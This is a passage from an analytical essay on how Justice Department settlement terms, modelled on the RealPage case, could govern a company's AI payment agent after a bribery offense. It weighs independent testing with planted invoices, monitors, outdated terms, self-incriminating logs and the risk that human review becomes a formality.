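Timing matters more, because the Guidelines give credit for a program that the company had at the time of the offense. Terms that the equipment maker accepts in a settlement come too late for the twelve invoices and could help only if an employee committed another offense later. A company that adopted similar controls before anything went wrong would have a much better claim to the credit.

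The duty to report failures could protect the company's credit by preventing a long delay in reporting an offense. But, as with SAP, a report made under such a duty probably would not count as voluntary, so by accepting the duty the company would reduce its chance of a declination for a second offense.

### Objections to using settlements this way

Monitors are now rare, so a plan for one may never be used in a bribery case. According to Davis Polk, Todd Blanche said as Deputy Attorney General that prosecutors would appoint monitors only in rare cases and could end a monitorship early if the company had met its obligations. RealPage's monitor is weak evidence against this, because Blanche was describing the Criminal Division's approach and RealPage is a civil antitrust case.

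But none of the eight draft terms depends on a monitor. The equipment maker could hire an independent tester for a few weeks a year and send the results to prosecutors itself. That would cost less and fit better with the Department's wish to limit the burden on companies. The company would choose the tester, though, and might prefer one who wrote easy tests. Prosecutors could reduce this risk by approving the tester and reading a sample of the invented invoices.

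Many monitors are lawyers or accountants who could not design these tests. This problem is easier to solve, because RealPage's monitor may hire consultants, and a bribery monitor could do the same within an approved budget. Prosecutors also need someone who can tell a good test from a bad one. The Department's Corporate Enforcement Section will oversee companies' compliance with criminal settlements, according to *Whistleblower program coming to DOJ's fraud division, McDonald says in memo* (Appel, 2026). If nobody there understands why testing 30 invoices in ten versions each does not give 300 independent trials, the section could accept a company's results as stronger evidence than they are.

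Detailed terms can also become outdated. Several of RealPage's restrictions refer to three models by name, though the restrictions may last seven years and few AI products survive that long unchanged. The settlement partly avoids this problem by covering any software or service that generates rents or recommendations for apartment buildings, whatever technology it uses. An exception lets the three named models account for differences between states, but any new model has to follow the stricter general rule. The U.S. Department of Justice can also ask the court within five years to add restrictions if it decides the original ones did not fully fix the problem.

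An agreement on payment agents could follow the same pattern. A term that requires tests "before any change to the model" should still make sense in 2029, but one that names a specific model and set of test invoices probably would not. Numerical limits are harder to write in a way that lasts. A 1 percent failure rate that is ambitious for one agent might be far too lenient for its successor, so prosecutors and the company should review the limit every year.

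Other companies may treat one company's settlement terms as rules for everyone, even though Blanche says the Department will not be a general regulator of AI. In the RealPage case, the Department wrote that its terms reflected the specific facts of that market. Prosecutors could write the same about the equipment maker's terms, but compliance officers elsewhere would probably copy them anyway because they would have few other examples. That would be reasonable if the terms were good, but bad terms would be expensive for the companies that copied them.

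Companies may worry more about creating evidence against themselves. The logs would show which warnings staff ignored, and the test reports would list the agent's weaknesses. RealPage's settlement restricts who can see the monitor's reports, but lets the government disclose them in its own legal proceedings, including before a grand jury. If someone else subpoenas them, RealPage gets a chance to object. The states are still pursuing their own claims, so a company in RealPage's position has good reason to care who else might get its records.

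This objection is strongest for a company that is not yet under investigation. Once the equipment maker has signed a settlement, it has admitted the facts and promised to cooperate, and a missing log could put it in breach. To make the duty to keep logs and report test results easier to accept, prosecutors could agree not to treat a weakness as a breach if the company found it through its own tests, reported it within 30 days and fixed it. That promise should not cover an actual bribe.

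That would not help with companies that prefer not to look for problems. A manager who reads about the equipment maker's settlement might decide that it is safest to run no tests and keep few records. Prosecutors can punish such a company only if they learn of a crime another way. The fraud division also plans a program to attract whistleblowers who have solid information about fraud by businesses, according to Appel, which could make this approach riskier. The RealPage settlement also requires the company to tell its employees every year that they may speak to the monitor without reprisal. An accounts clerk who saw the twelve invoices might be more useful than any detector, but only if the clerk believed such a promise. Settlements are still a poor remedy, because they apply only to companies that prosecutors have already caught.

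Human approval may become a formality. People who approve hundreds of payments a day tend to stop reading them, and Albemarle's managers approved suspicious commissions even when they could see that something was wrong. Under the broker term, only about one of the equipment maker's payments a day would need approval, so the reviewer could spend 20 minutes on each without delaying many shipments.

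The equipment maker also should not rate reviewers on how fast they approve invoices or how rarely they disagree with the agent, for the same reason that RealPage may not give customers incentives to accept its recommendations. The planted invoices would then show whether reviewers were still paying attention. If a reviewer approved three planted invoices in a row, the company would know that the reviewer's approval was not a real control, and it could replace the reviewer or the process before a corrupt broker discovered the weakness.
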